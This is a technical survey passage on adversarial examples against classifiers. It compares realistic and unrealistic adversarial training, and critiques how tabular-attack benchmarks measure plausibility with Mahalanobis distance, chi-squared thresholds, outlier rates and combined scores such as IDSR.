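Suppose an attack on a loan model produces two records that the model misclassifies. One has an income of $68,000 and debts typical of that income, and the model wrongly rejects it. An honest customer may one day submit the same record, so this error is a fault in the bank's ordinary service. The other record describes a 19-year-old with forty years of employment. Since no honest customer would fit that description, this error seems to matter only if someone attacks the model.

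Stutz and colleagues tested this connection by training classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the classifiers made fewer errors on new images, and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed, except against classifiers trained on adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data from the same source. The relationship was clear for the synthetic letters and handwritten characters but weaker for pictures of clothing, where the on-manifold examples were less like real errors.

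They also trained classifiers on on-manifold examples. This improved accuracy on new synthetic letters, especially with few training images, but the benefit shrank as the manifold became harder to approximate. Training on the worst-case shifts and rotations, which needs no learned manifold, restored the benefit on real images.

An ordinary test set measures how often such errors occur, but it is likely to miss rare ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses, where a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A directed search may find the fault, but it does not measure how often it occurs. Even if an attack finds plausible failures near 90% of the original inputs, those failures could be extremely rare in practice.

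Ordinary use also produces inputs that look implausible. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. Clerks mistype ages, and sensors break. A plausibility test fitted to past records might discard such inputs, although the system will receive them even without an attacker. The relevance argument is therefore a good reason to care about errors on plausible inputs, but it only weakly justifies ignoring errors on implausible ones.

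### Training on realistic examples

Adversarial training, or hardening, teaches a model to give the correct label to adversarial examples. Most researchers generate these examples with fast, general methods such as PGD, because realistic attacks can be very slow. One such attack, AIMED, modifies Windows malware and runs each new version in an isolated machine to check that it still works. In experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, AIMED took about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD.

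Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic examples, which take less computation to generate, can protect models against realistic attacks. They hardened some models on these examples and others on realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack on both. The table gives the share of attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly.

| Task and dataset | Attack in the test | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
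|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Text, offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| Text, news | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic examples were misspellings from DeepWordBug, and the realistic ones were synonym substitutions from TextFooler. The test attack was PWWS, which also substitutes synonyms and which none of the models had trained on. Training on misspellings gave between a third and just over half as much protection as training on synonyms, and using four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap.

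In the task of detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers), none of the PGD examples obeyed the rules of traffic data, yet training on them gave complete protection against FENCE, an attack that obeys those rules. PGD training also reduced the detectors' ordinary performance less than FENCE training did. On Virut, the detector's score for ranking botnet traffic above normal traffic fell from 80.0 to 78.8 after PGD training and to 71.9 after FENCE training.

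For malware, the PGD examples gave almost no protection, but lack of realism is only one possible reason. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the PGD examples came from a separate neural network. Another program, MoEvA2, produced examples that satisfied all the rules Dyrmishi and colleagues had written for the malware features, but training on them slightly lowered accuracy, to 75.8%. Only AIMED's examples helped, and the test attack was also AIMED, so some of the advantage of realistic training may come from training on the attack used in the test.

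Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones. They compared the directions of the two kinds of perturbation using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 on the botnet datasets, where both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. It averaged 0.39 for malware and about 0.9 for text. Since the protection for text was only partial despite the high similarity, direction can't be the whole explanation. The synonym examples were spread more widely than the misspelled ones, which may have left gaps in what the model learned.

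In this study, "realistic" means that an example is a working object or obeys its domain's rules, which is closer to validity than to plausibility. AIMED's files still worked as malware, but on average they were 42 times as far from the originals as the nearest harmless file that the detector classified correctly. A statistical test might well reject some of them as outliers.

The study's text classifiers used DistilBERT, a small language model even by 2022 standards, so the study's percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Later experiments on images tested closeness to the data more directly. Xiao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples, on examples from a latent-space attack, or on both, and measured the networks' accuracy under each attack.

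| Training | Unaltered images | PGD | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| PGD examples | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Latent-space examples | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Each kind of training protected mainly against its own attack. Latent-space training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 13 percentage points but raised accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, from 74.7% to 78.1%. The improvement in generalisation that Stutz and colleagues found evidently does not always occur.

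Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) combine the two approaches in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*. Their training attack keeps the usual L-infinity budget, but maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty for moving away from an estimated manifold of the correct class. They measure this distance using the features a network extracts from images. They tested the method on a version of CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, in which the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. Adding the penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, from 25.9% to 27.6% overall and from 12.1% to 15.8% for rare classes. The full method, which also spaces the classes evenly, reached 34.6% overall and 20.0% for rare classes.

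It is doubtful that the penalty measures distance from a manifold. The published formula for training each class's generator pairs random codes with random examples, so the generator minimises it by producing the class average for every code. The penalty may therefore do little more than pull examples towards the centre of their class. The tests also used norm-bounded attacks, so the gains do not show how the method would perform against a realistic attacker.

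### What implausible errors reveal

An error on an input that could never occur may still show how a model differs from people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random static and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 0.9. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied, using the participation ratio:

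(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method put the dimension of the photographs at about 20. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network, compared with about 20 for photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment".

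One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that the network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, so any picture of a dog lies close to it. A simplified model treats the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With D = 3,072, the first term falls from about 509 when d is 20 to 2 when d is 3,060.

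Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower dimension, as this account predicts. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times the figure for photographs. Samples from most of the networks looked like noise, but one network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, in classes where its ratio was between 80 and 140.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between networks and people, because it sets everything a network accepts against photographs from a dataset, whereas people also recognise cats in drawings and grainy prints. The sampling method also affects the ratio. The search starts from static, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. When a tiny step is enough, the samples keep nearly all of that variation, so a ratio near 3,072 mainly shows that the network is confident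 about something very like static. That is still a striking difference from human vision, and a test limited to plausible images would not have revealed it.

It is less certain that high dimension causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them at least partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features then interfere with one another, and an attack can combine many small interferences into a large error. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis note that researchers have not agreed on a mechanism.

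### Which criterion suits which purpose

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for testing robustness: to defend against a real attacker, to find the worst case in an unpredictable environment, and to compare machines with people. These goals require different criteria.

A test that simulates a real attacker should allow any input that would serve the attacker's purpose, such as spam that still carries its advertisement or malware that still runs. The test should require plausibility only if a person or program inspects the input, and the simulated attacker should then know about that inspection. For training, the malware results support using examples that resemble the expected attack, although the botnet results suggest that examples that take little compute to generate are worth trying first.

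Plausibility is the best criterion for finding the worst case in ordinary use. An altered input should be something the real source could produce, and its true label should stay the same. The evaluator should also include known hazards that past data may not contain, such as a broken sensor or a fallen sign.

If the goal is to compare models with people, requiring adversarial examples to be plausible would exclude some of the most revealing cases. The examples only need to be ones that people still classify correctly, and a norm bound small enough to preserve the label is a convenient way to ensure this.

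Carlini and colleagues defend norm-bounded tests by arguing that a model that fails them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. Results from Xiao and colleagues on handwritten digits include an exception, though only for one latent-space attack. A network trained on latent-space examples had 96.8% accuracy under that attack but 2.1% under PGD, a norm-bounded attack. A network trained on PGD examples had 95.5% accuracy under PGD but 15.5% under the latent-space attack.

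## Measuring deviation and the outlier rate

To judge whether an altered table row is plausible, an evaluator needs to measure how far the row departs from the usual patterns in the data. In their 2024 study of attacks on tables, He and colleagues call this "deviation" and include it among the seven properties they use to assess imperceptibility.

| Property | What the attack should do | How to assess it |
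|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Stay close to the original record | A norm of the change |
| Sparsity | Change few columns | Number of columns changed |
| Deviation | Keep to the statistical patterns of the data | Mahalanobis distance |
| Sensitivity | Avoid columns that vary little | Each numerical change divided by the column's standard deviation, then summed |
| Immutability | Leave fixed attributes alone, such as race | Inspection of examples |
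| Feasibility | Keep values within a practical range | Comparison with known ranges |
| Feature interdependency | Keep related columns consistent, such as age and age group | Inspection of examples |

Proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity have formulas, so He and colleagues average them over all the altered records. The other three depend on domain knowledge, because statistics alone can't show which attributes must stay fixed. Of the first four, only deviation accounts for how columns vary together.

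### From standard deviations to the Mahalanobis distance

A simple measure of how unusual a value is within a single column is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. If incomes average $60,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, an income of $100,000 is two standard deviations above the mean. With two unrelated columns, an evaluator can measure this distance in each and combine the two distances using Pythagoras's theorem.

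This method fails when the columns are related. If debts rise with incomes, a high income with low debt is much rarer than one with high debt, but counting column by column can give both the same score. The data vary widely along one diagonal, where income and debt rise or fall together, and narrowly along the other. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) counts standard deviations along these diagonals instead of the columns.

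Let g be the gap between two points, with one entry per column. Let V be the covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and how much each pair of columns varies together. V has d perpendicular principal directions, where d is the number of columns, and the data are uncorrelated along them. If the data have variance λᵢ along direction i and the gap has length cᵢ in that direction, the gap covers cᵢ/√λᵢ standard deviations. Pythagoras's theorem then gives:

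MD = √(c₁²/λ₁ + … + c_d²/λ_d) = √(g V⁻¹ gᵀ)

The two forms are equal because V⁻¹, the inverse of V, has the same principal directions, with 1/λᵢ in place of each λᵢ.

Suppose income and debt each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is then 1.9 along the diagonal where they move together and 0.1 along the other. For a gap of (a, b), the formula becomes:

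MD² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

| Step | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | MD² | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +1, debt +1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.2 / 0.19 = 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Income +1, debt −1 | 1.41 | 1 | 3.8 / 0.19 = 20 | 4.47 |

The two steps have identical norms, but the one that raises income and cuts debt is more than four times as long in MD. Sensitivity is also the same for both steps, at 2, because it divides each change by a standard deviation and ignores the correlation.

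MD also doesn't depend on how the numerical columns are scaled, an arbitrary choice that affects norms on tabular data. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars, or from a 0-to-1 scale to standard deviations, changes the gap and the covariance matrix in ways that cancel out. Taking the logarithm of income still changes the MD, because it changes the shape of the data.

MD can distinguish between attacks that have similar L2 norms, as results for breast cancer records with 30 numerical columns show. He and colleagues ran FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 against logistic regression and a small neural network. The average L2 norms were 1.53 and 1.42, respectively, but the average deviation was 0.71 against logistic regression and 0.28 against the network. The changes that made logistic regression misclassify records went much further against the correlations in the data.

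The published deviations are useful for comparing attacks, but their absolute size is doubtful. On diabetes records with eight columns, FGSM's average L2 norm against logistic regression was 0.78 and its average deviation was 0.14. With eight standardised columns, the variance along any direction is at most 8, so the average MD should be at least 0.78/√8, or 0.28. Scaling the columns to between 0 and 1 instead would raise this minimum. A constant factor may be missing, because deviation is about 0.17 to 0.18 times the L2 norm for every attack on that model. Such an error would not change the ranking of the attacks, but it would make the values unsuitable for comparison with a statistical threshold.

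### The chi-squared threshold

An MD of 4.47 is hard to interpret without knowing the MDs of real records. We can derive their distribution if the data follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to several columns). A real record's positions along the d principal directions, measured from the mean in standard deviations, are then d independent draws from a standard bell curve. MD² is the sum of their squares, and the distribution of such a sum is called chi-squared with d degrees of freedom.

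The usual threshold is the 95th percentile of this distribution. In two dimensions, the share of records with MD² above t is e^(−t/2). Setting this share to 0.05 gives t = 5.99, so the threshold for MD is √5.99, or 2.45. A record that lies (1, 1) from the mean is unremarkable, since 59% of real records have a larger MD, but only about one real record in 22,000 has a larger MD than a record at (1, −1).

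The cut-off rises with the number of dimensions because each dimension adds to MD². The average MD² of real records is d, so a typical record with 30 columns is about 5.5 from the mean, and the cut-off is 6.62. An evaluator who kept the two-dimensional cut-off of 2.45 would flag almost every real record.

The outlier rate is the share of altered inputs whose MD exceeds the cut-off. A 95% threshold flags 5% of real records if the data are Gaussian and the evaluator knows the true mean and covariance.

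### Three distances under one name

The formula for MD measures a gap, and studies of tabular attacks differ over which gap they measure.

In their 2024 study, He and colleagues average the distance from each original record to its altered version, without using a threshold. An early version of their *TabAttackBench* adds a threshold, counting an altered record as an outlier if its distance from the original exceeds the square root of the chi-squared value. However, their explanation describes an outlier as a point unexpectedly far from the centre of the distribution, not from the original record.

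The published version of *TabAttackBench* defines an outlier by its distance from the data mean, but its formula for the outlier rate uses the distance from the original record. Only the distance from the mean matches the chi-squared argument. It is also the distance a working detector can calculate, since a detector has no access to the original record. Alibi Detect's *Mahalanobis outlier detection on KDD Cup ‘99 dataset*, a software example for detecting network intrusions, scores each record by its distance from the centre of the data and flags it if the score exceeds a user-set threshold.

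*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* also measures distance from a mean, but in the latent space of a VAE. The VAE encodes each record as 8 or 16 numbers, and MD is the distance from the altered code to the average code of the training data. This avoids calculating a covariance matrix over categorical columns. Training also penalises the VAE if the codes' distribution departs from a Gaussian, which should make the chi-squared threshold more suitable. But the penalty's weight was only 0.0001 to 0.01, so the codes may still be far from Gaussian.

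The latent distance depends on what the encoder preserves, and an encoder trained only on real records may give a strange record an ordinary code. An ordinary code doesn't guarantee an ordinary record either, because the decoder can introduce errors when it rebuilds the row that the classifier receives. On German credit records, the VAE rebuilt only 74% of the categorical entries correctly even without an attack. The metric also gives the paper's own attack an advantage, because that attack creates altered records by searching for small changes in the same latent space that the metric uses.

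### When the distances disagree

The distance a record has moved and its distance from the mean can lead to opposite conclusions about it. The table shows two examples in which income and debt are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9, with the cut-off at 2.45.

| Original record | Altered record | Distance moved | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, −1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3.08, outlier | 1.54, normal |
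| (1.2, 0.2) | (1.5, −0.1) | 1.34, normal | 3.65, outlier |

In the first row, a customer with a low income and a small debt claims a high income and a large debt. The change is very large, but the new record looks like that of many other customers. In the second row, a customer slightly overstates a high income and slightly understates a moderate debt. The original record was already near the edge of the data, 2.35 from the mean, and the small change moves it outside.

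The distance moved therefore measures proximity. It improves on a norm by accounting for the spread and correlation of the columns, but it doesn't test whether the altered record could be real. For example, suppose we replace one real record with another drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution. The difference between them has twice the covariance of a single record, so its MD² is twice a chi-squared variable, and the threshold flags far more than 5% of such replacements.

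| Dimensions | 95% chi-squared value | Cut-off for MD | Pairs of real records flagged by distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.99 | 2.45 | 22% |
| 8 | 15.51 | 3.94 | 46% |
| 16 | 26.30 | 5.13 | 66% |
| 30 | 43.77 | 6.62 | 86% |
| 50 | 67.50 | 8.22 | 96% |

If an attacker replaced every record in a 30-column dataset with a randomly chosen real one, the outlier rate would be 86% when measured by distance moved, but the expected 5% when measured by distance from the mean.

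Testing only the distance moved can also be too lenient. Suppose a typical record with 30 columns has an MD² of 30 from the mean, and it is altered by a change whose MD² is also 30. The change passes the test because 30 is below the limit of 43.8. But if the direction of the change is unrelated to the record's position, the two squared distances add to about 60 on average, so the altered record usually ends up well outside the limit.

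The choice of gap matters most for attacks with a fixed L-infinity budget. Suppose 30 uncorrelated columns run from 0 to 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. An FGSM attack that shifts every column by 0.3 moves the record two standard deviations in each, giving an MD of 2√30, or about 11. Measuring the distance moved would flag every such record wherever it ended up, so the budget alone would produce an outlier rate of 100%.

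The results of *TabAttackBench* suggest that its experiments measured each adversarial example's distance from the mean, not from the original record. On Adult, a dataset of census records, the C&W attack produced an average L2 change that rounds to 0.00 against at least one model, yet the paper reports outlier rates of 14% to 34% for C&W, depending on the model. Records that hardly moved should rarely count as outliers if the test measures how far they moved, but many could if it measures distance from the mean and they were already far from it. This evidence is not conclusive, because a nearly singular covariance matrix can turn a tiny change into a large distance.

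### A missing square in the latent-space test

The chi-squared value is a limit on MD², so an evaluator must either square the distance or take the square root of the limit. The formula printed in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* compares the unsquared distance with the chi-squared value. This raises the cut-off from 5.13 to 26.3 for a 16-dimensional code and from 3.94 to 15.5 for an 8-dimensional code. If the codes were Gaussian, almost no real record would exceed the printed limits.

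This could be a misprint or a description of the test that the experiments ran, and the published results contain evidence for both. On electricity market records, FGSM had an outlier rate of 0.0% against all three classifiers, despite a large perturbation budget. It succeeded on 298 of 500 records against one of them. A correct 95% threshold would flag about 15 of 298 real Gaussian records, so finding none suggests that the threshold is far too loose or that the codes have unusually few extreme values.

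However, the threshold flagged 16.5% of the VAE attack's results on Adult against one model. The latent changes in this experiment had an average L2 norm of only about 0.85 at the strongest setting tested. It's hard to see how such small changes could push so many codes more than 26 standard deviations from the mean. The VAE may have barely used some of its latent dimensions. The codes would then have almost no variance there, and even a small change would cover many standard deviations.

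Until someone checks which comparison the code makes, a low outlier rate from this paper is weak evidence that the altered records are plausible. If the code follows the printed formula, applying the correct threshold could only raise the rates. Comparisons between attacks are more reliable because every attack on a given dataset was measured against the same threshold, but a stricter threshold could change their ranking.

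### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

MD summarises a dataset by its mean and covariance, but datasets with very different distributions can share both. The chi-squared threshold is exact only when the data are Gaussian.

MD can be misleading when records form clusters. Suppose half of a company's staff work about 10 hours a week and the other half about 40, with a standard deviation of 2 hours within each group. The overall mean is 25 hours and the overall standard deviation is about 15. A record of 25 hours has an MD of 0, the best possible score, although nobody works close to 25 hours. A real record of 40 hours has an MD of about 1. The 95% range runs from about −5 to 55 hours, so the test would accept negative hours. An attack that moves records into the gap between two clusters can therefore lower its outlier rate by making the records less realistic. Measuring the distance to the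 nearest cluster would help, as would estimating how densely real records fill each region.

Columns such as income, debt and waiting time are often skewed, with a long tail of high values. If incomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $50,000, their standard deviation is also $50,000, so a 95% test accepts any income from −$48,000 to $148,000. The test flags about 5.2% of real incomes, close to the intended 5%, but all of them belong to high earners, and an impossible income of −$40,000 passes. The overall rate also moves further from 5% as the number of skewed columns grows. With 30 independent columns of this shape, the chi-squared threshold would flag roughly 15% of real records.

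The one-hot columns for a single feature always add up to 1, so the data have no variance in the direction that would change this sum. The covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis distance (MD) requires. In *TabAttackBench*, eight categorical features of the Adult dataset become 99 of its 105 columns. This creates at least eight such directions, so the correct number of degrees of freedom is at most 97.

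Different ways of repairing the matrix can give different scores. Suppose an attack on a two-category feature leaves "married" at 1 but raises "single" from 0 to 0.3, so the columns add up to 1.3 instead of 1. A pseudo-inverse skips directions without variance, so it ignores the part of the change that alters the sum. Adding 0.000001 to every variance makes the matrix invertible, but that part then counts as about 212 standard deviations. Dropping one column per feature also makes it invertible, but the score then depends on which column the evaluator drops. Rounding the record to valid categories first removes the disagreement.

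Even when categories are valid, MD measures how rare a category is rather than how well it fits. For a feature unrelated to the other columns, a category held by a share p of the records adds 1/p − 1 to MD². With 97 degrees of freedom, the limit on MD² is about 121, so a category held by fewer than 0.8% of records can on its own make a genuine record an outlier.

The distance moved has a similar problem. A switch between categories with shares p and q has an MD² of 1/p + 1/q. If 2% of customers are nurses, 0.2% are midwives and 10% are sales clerks, changing "nurse" to "midwife" gives an MD of 23.5, while changing it to "sales clerk" gives 7.7. Unlike a norm, MD distinguishes between changes of occupation, but in this example it gives a smaller distance for the change to a common occupation than for the change to a similar one.

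**Small samples.** The evaluator must estimate the covariance matrix, which for 30 columns contains 465 separate numbers. If there are no more records than columns, the estimated matrix has no inverse. With only a few more, the estimate greatly understates the variance in some directions, so the distances computed for new records are too large. For 30 Gaussian columns, about 46% of new real records would exceed the standard cut-off if the covariance matrix were estimated from 100 records.

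In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc raise the same concern about image-recognition networks, where detectors often fit a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution to too few observations. The breast cancer data in *TabAttackBench* have 398 training records. With so few records for 30 columns, the standard cut-off would flag about 11% of new records, more than twice the intended share, even if the data were perfectly Gaussian.

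### The outlier rate of clean data

Each of these problems changes how many unaltered records the threshold flags, so an outlier rate means little on its own. If an attack has an outlier rate of 20% and the test flags 5% of unaltered records, the attack has probably pushed many records out of the normal range, but if the test flags 19%, the attack may have pushed out almost none. Studies should run the test on unaltered records that were not used to fit the mean and covariance, and report that rate beside the attack's.

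If the experiments did measure from the mean, the C&W attack on Adult had an outlier rate of at least 14% even though it barely moved the records. Most of those outliers were probably outliers before the attack. The benchmark also reports high outlier rates on breast cancer records, even for attacks that make small changes. He and colleagues attribute this to tightly clustered data that leave little room for alteration, but the rates could also be high because many of the records were already outliers.

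A second number is useful because the change in total outliers doesn't show how many records moved in each direction. Suppose 150 of 1,000 records fail the test before an attack and 200 fail afterwards. The attack may have pushed 50 records out of the normal range, or it may have pushed out 200 while bringing all 150 original outliers back in. Counting the records that passed before the attack but failed afterwards distinguishes the two cases, giving 50 in the first and 200 in the second.

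The clean-data rate should also be measured on the unaltered versions of the records that the attack's rate covers. This matters when the attack's rate covers only successful attacks, because those records may differ from the rest, for example by lying closer to the boundary between two labels. The published rates in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* appear to cover only successes, although the paper's formula divides by all the altered records. With 500 test records, any share of the total must be a multiple of 0.2%. The 16.5% rate on Adult is not, but it matches 42 of 255 successes.

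Calculating the outlier rate only over successful attacks can also leave very few records. On German credit data, the VAE attack had an outlier rate of 0.0% against one model, but it succeeded on only 9.4% of records, or about 14. If the test flagged 5% of genuine records, a random sample of 14 genuine records would contain no outliers about half the time.

An outlier rate below that of the clean data doesn't necessarily mean the altered records are more realistic. Real data include unusual people, so a set of altered records with no outliers may be unnaturally close to the average. An attack could get a perfect score by moving every record towards the mean, even if the mean falls in an empty gap between clusters.

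Unaltered records can't serve as a baseline for the distance moved, because their distance is always 0. An evaluator can instead draw random pairs of real records from the test set, measure the distance between the two records in each pair and report how many pairs exceed the cut-off. On Gaussian data with 30 columns, an attack with an 80% outlier rate for distance moved would move records less than randomly swapping one customer's record for another's would.

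## Scores that combine success with plausibility

An attack that returns every record unchanged is useless, but it gets a perfect deviation score if deviation means distance from the original record. If deviation means distance from the data mean, the attack's outlier rate equals that of the clean data. Another attack might fool the model every time, but only by submitting records that no real applicant could have. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how often an attack succeeds and how plausible its results are, and researchers who study tabular data have tried to combine the two into one score.

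### In-distribution success rate

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* introduces the in-distribution success rate (IDSR):

IDSR = ASR × (1 − outlier rate)

FGSM fooled a small neural network on 95.8% of 500 Adult census records, but 78.2% of the results counted as outliers. The formula gives 0.958 × 0.218, or about 21% (the paper reports 20.8%).

The product of the success rate and one minus the outlier rate equals the share of attempts that both succeed and stay in distribution if success and outlier status are independent, or if the outlier rate covers only the successes. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. For example, if 100 attempts produce 50 successes and 50 outliers, the product is 25%, but the true share can be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how many of the successes are outliers.

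| Overlap | Success, normal | Success, outlier | Failure, normal | Failure, outlier | Product | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every outlier is a failure | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25% | 50% |
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25% | 25% |
| Every outlier is a success | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25% | 0% |

If a share s of attempts succeed and a share o are outliers, the share that succeed without being outliers is at least s − o (or 0 if that is negative) and at most the smaller of s and 1 − o. These limits are close together when nearly every attempt succeeds. If the outlier rate in the FGSM example covered all 500 attempts, the limits would be 17.6% and 21.8%. With a success rate of 73.4% and an outlier rate of 31.9%, they would be 41.5% and 68.1%.

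Success and plausibility are unlikely to be independent in practice. Some attacks search for the smallest change that works and return the original record if they find none. Most of their outliers will be successes, so the product will be too high. PGD keeps moving a record that is hard to misclassify towards the edge of its budget. Its failures may therefore be less plausible than its successes, which would make the product too low.

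The paper's printed formula for the outlier rate would create this problem, but its published rates appear to cover only successes. As evidence, all 57 IDSR values for the four datasets with 500 test records correspond to whole numbers of records. Products of two separate rates often would not. For example, DeltaZ, an attack that rescales the entries of a record's latent code, has an outlier rate of 31.9% and an IDSR of 50.0% against the same network on Adult. These figures fit 367 successes, of which 117 were outliers and 250 were not. The published values are therefore probably sound, but anyone who implements the printed formula may get different ones.

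The simplest remedy is to count the attempts that both fool the model and pass the outlier test, then divide by the total number of attempts. This doesn't assume independence. The non-detectable attack success rate, a measure for text attacks, follows the same idea. Studies should also publish all four counts in the table above, because attacks with the same IDSR can differ greatly.

Under IDSR, a success that a detector would flag counts the same as a failed attempt, so attacks with similar scores can differ widely in how many outliers they produce. On the Phishing dataset, which describes websites, the paper's own VAE attack had an IDSR of 80.6% against the neural network and DeltaZ had 79.6%, a difference of five records. The published rates imply that the VAE attack fooled the network 490 times and produced 87 outliers in doing so, while DeltaZ fooled it 413 times and produced 15. An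 attacker who expects an investigation after the first few alarms would prefer DeltaZ.

IDSR also needs a baseline because, like ASR, it can count the model's ordinary errors as successes even when an attack changes nothing. Attacking only correctly classified records fixes this for attacks that alter records directly. A VAE attack needs a further check, because encoding and decoding a record can change the model's prediction even when the attack doesn't alter the latent code. The evaluator should encode and decode the records without the attack and report how many predictions change.

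The clean outlier rate also limits the score. If an attack flips every prediction with negligible changes but 20% of the original records are outliers, its IDSR is only 80%. Counting only records that passed the outlier test before the attack removes this limit.

### The imperceptibility score

He and colleagues take a different approach in *TabAttackBench*. Their imperceptibility score combines an attack's average L2 distance, its sparsity rate (the share of columns changed), its outlier rate and its average sensitivity. Lower is better for all four. After rescaling the L2 distance and sensitivity, they take the harmonic mean:

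score = 4 / (1/proximity + 1/sparsity + 1/outlier rate + 1/sensitivity)

In an early version of the benchmark, He and colleagues explain that the harmonic mean is more sensitive to low values, so a deficiency in any one measure should noticeably affect the score. That reasoning works when high values are good, as in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of a classifier's precision and recall, which falls if either is poor. In the imperceptibility score, low values are good, so the best of the four measures dominates and hides the others.

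The table compares two invented attacks. Attack A is very good on one measure and poor on three, while attack B is moderate on all four. The last column is computed after subtracting each measure from 1, so that high values are good.

| Attack | Four measures | Harmonic mean (lower is better) | Arithmetic mean (lower is better) | Harmonic mean after reversal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
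| A | 0.05, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The published score rates A as far less perceptible than B, but B does better on both alternatives. The harmonic mean of four positive numbers is less than four times the smallest, so A would score below 0.2 however bad its other three measures were.

One-hot encoding makes this a practical problem. Only six of Adult's 105 encoded columns are numerical, so an attack that changes all six but no categories has a sparsity rate of 6/105, or 0.057. Even if its other three measures were all 1, including an outlier rate of 100%, its score would be only 0.195. FGSM comes close to this against the benchmark's neural networks. It changes most of the numerical columns, leaves the categories almost untouched and turns nearly every record into an outlier. The same behaviour on a dataset without categories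 would give a sparsity rate near 1 and a much worse score.

The early version also has an error in its formula, which puts 4 in the numerator but gives each measure a weight of 0.25 in the denominator, so the result is four times the harmonic mean. Attack A would score 0.64 instead of 0.16, and an attack with all four measures at 0.5 would score 2. The published version corrects this by setting the weights to 1. The extra factor would not change the ranking of attacks, but it would distort comparisons between scores from the two versions.

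The rescaling also changed between versions, and both methods have problems. The early version replaces each L2 distance or sensitivity x with ln(x + 1), which is meant to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. But the result exceeds 1 whenever x is above 1.72. For example, PGD's largest average L2 distance on Adult, 4.42, becomes 1.69. The published version uses min-max scaling, which assigns 0 to the smallest value in the comparison and 1 to the largest. The formula then divides by 0 for the attack with the smallest distance. Taking the limit instead gives that attack a perfect score of 0, regardless of the other measures.

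Min-max scores also depend on which attacks the study includes. If three attacks have average distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, the middle one scales to 0.3. Adding a fourth attack with an average distance of 4.2 lowers that score to 0.075, even though the middle attack's records have not changed.

He and colleagues keep the imperceptibility score separate from attack success. In the early version of their paper, they plot one against the other. They count an attack as effective if its success rate exceeds 0.659, the highest that random noise achieved, and as imperceptible if its score is below 0.181, the lowest that noise achieved. Most DeepFool results were both effective and imperceptible. FGSM, BIM and PGD were effective but perceptible. C&W results fell into two groups, both imperceptible but only one effective.

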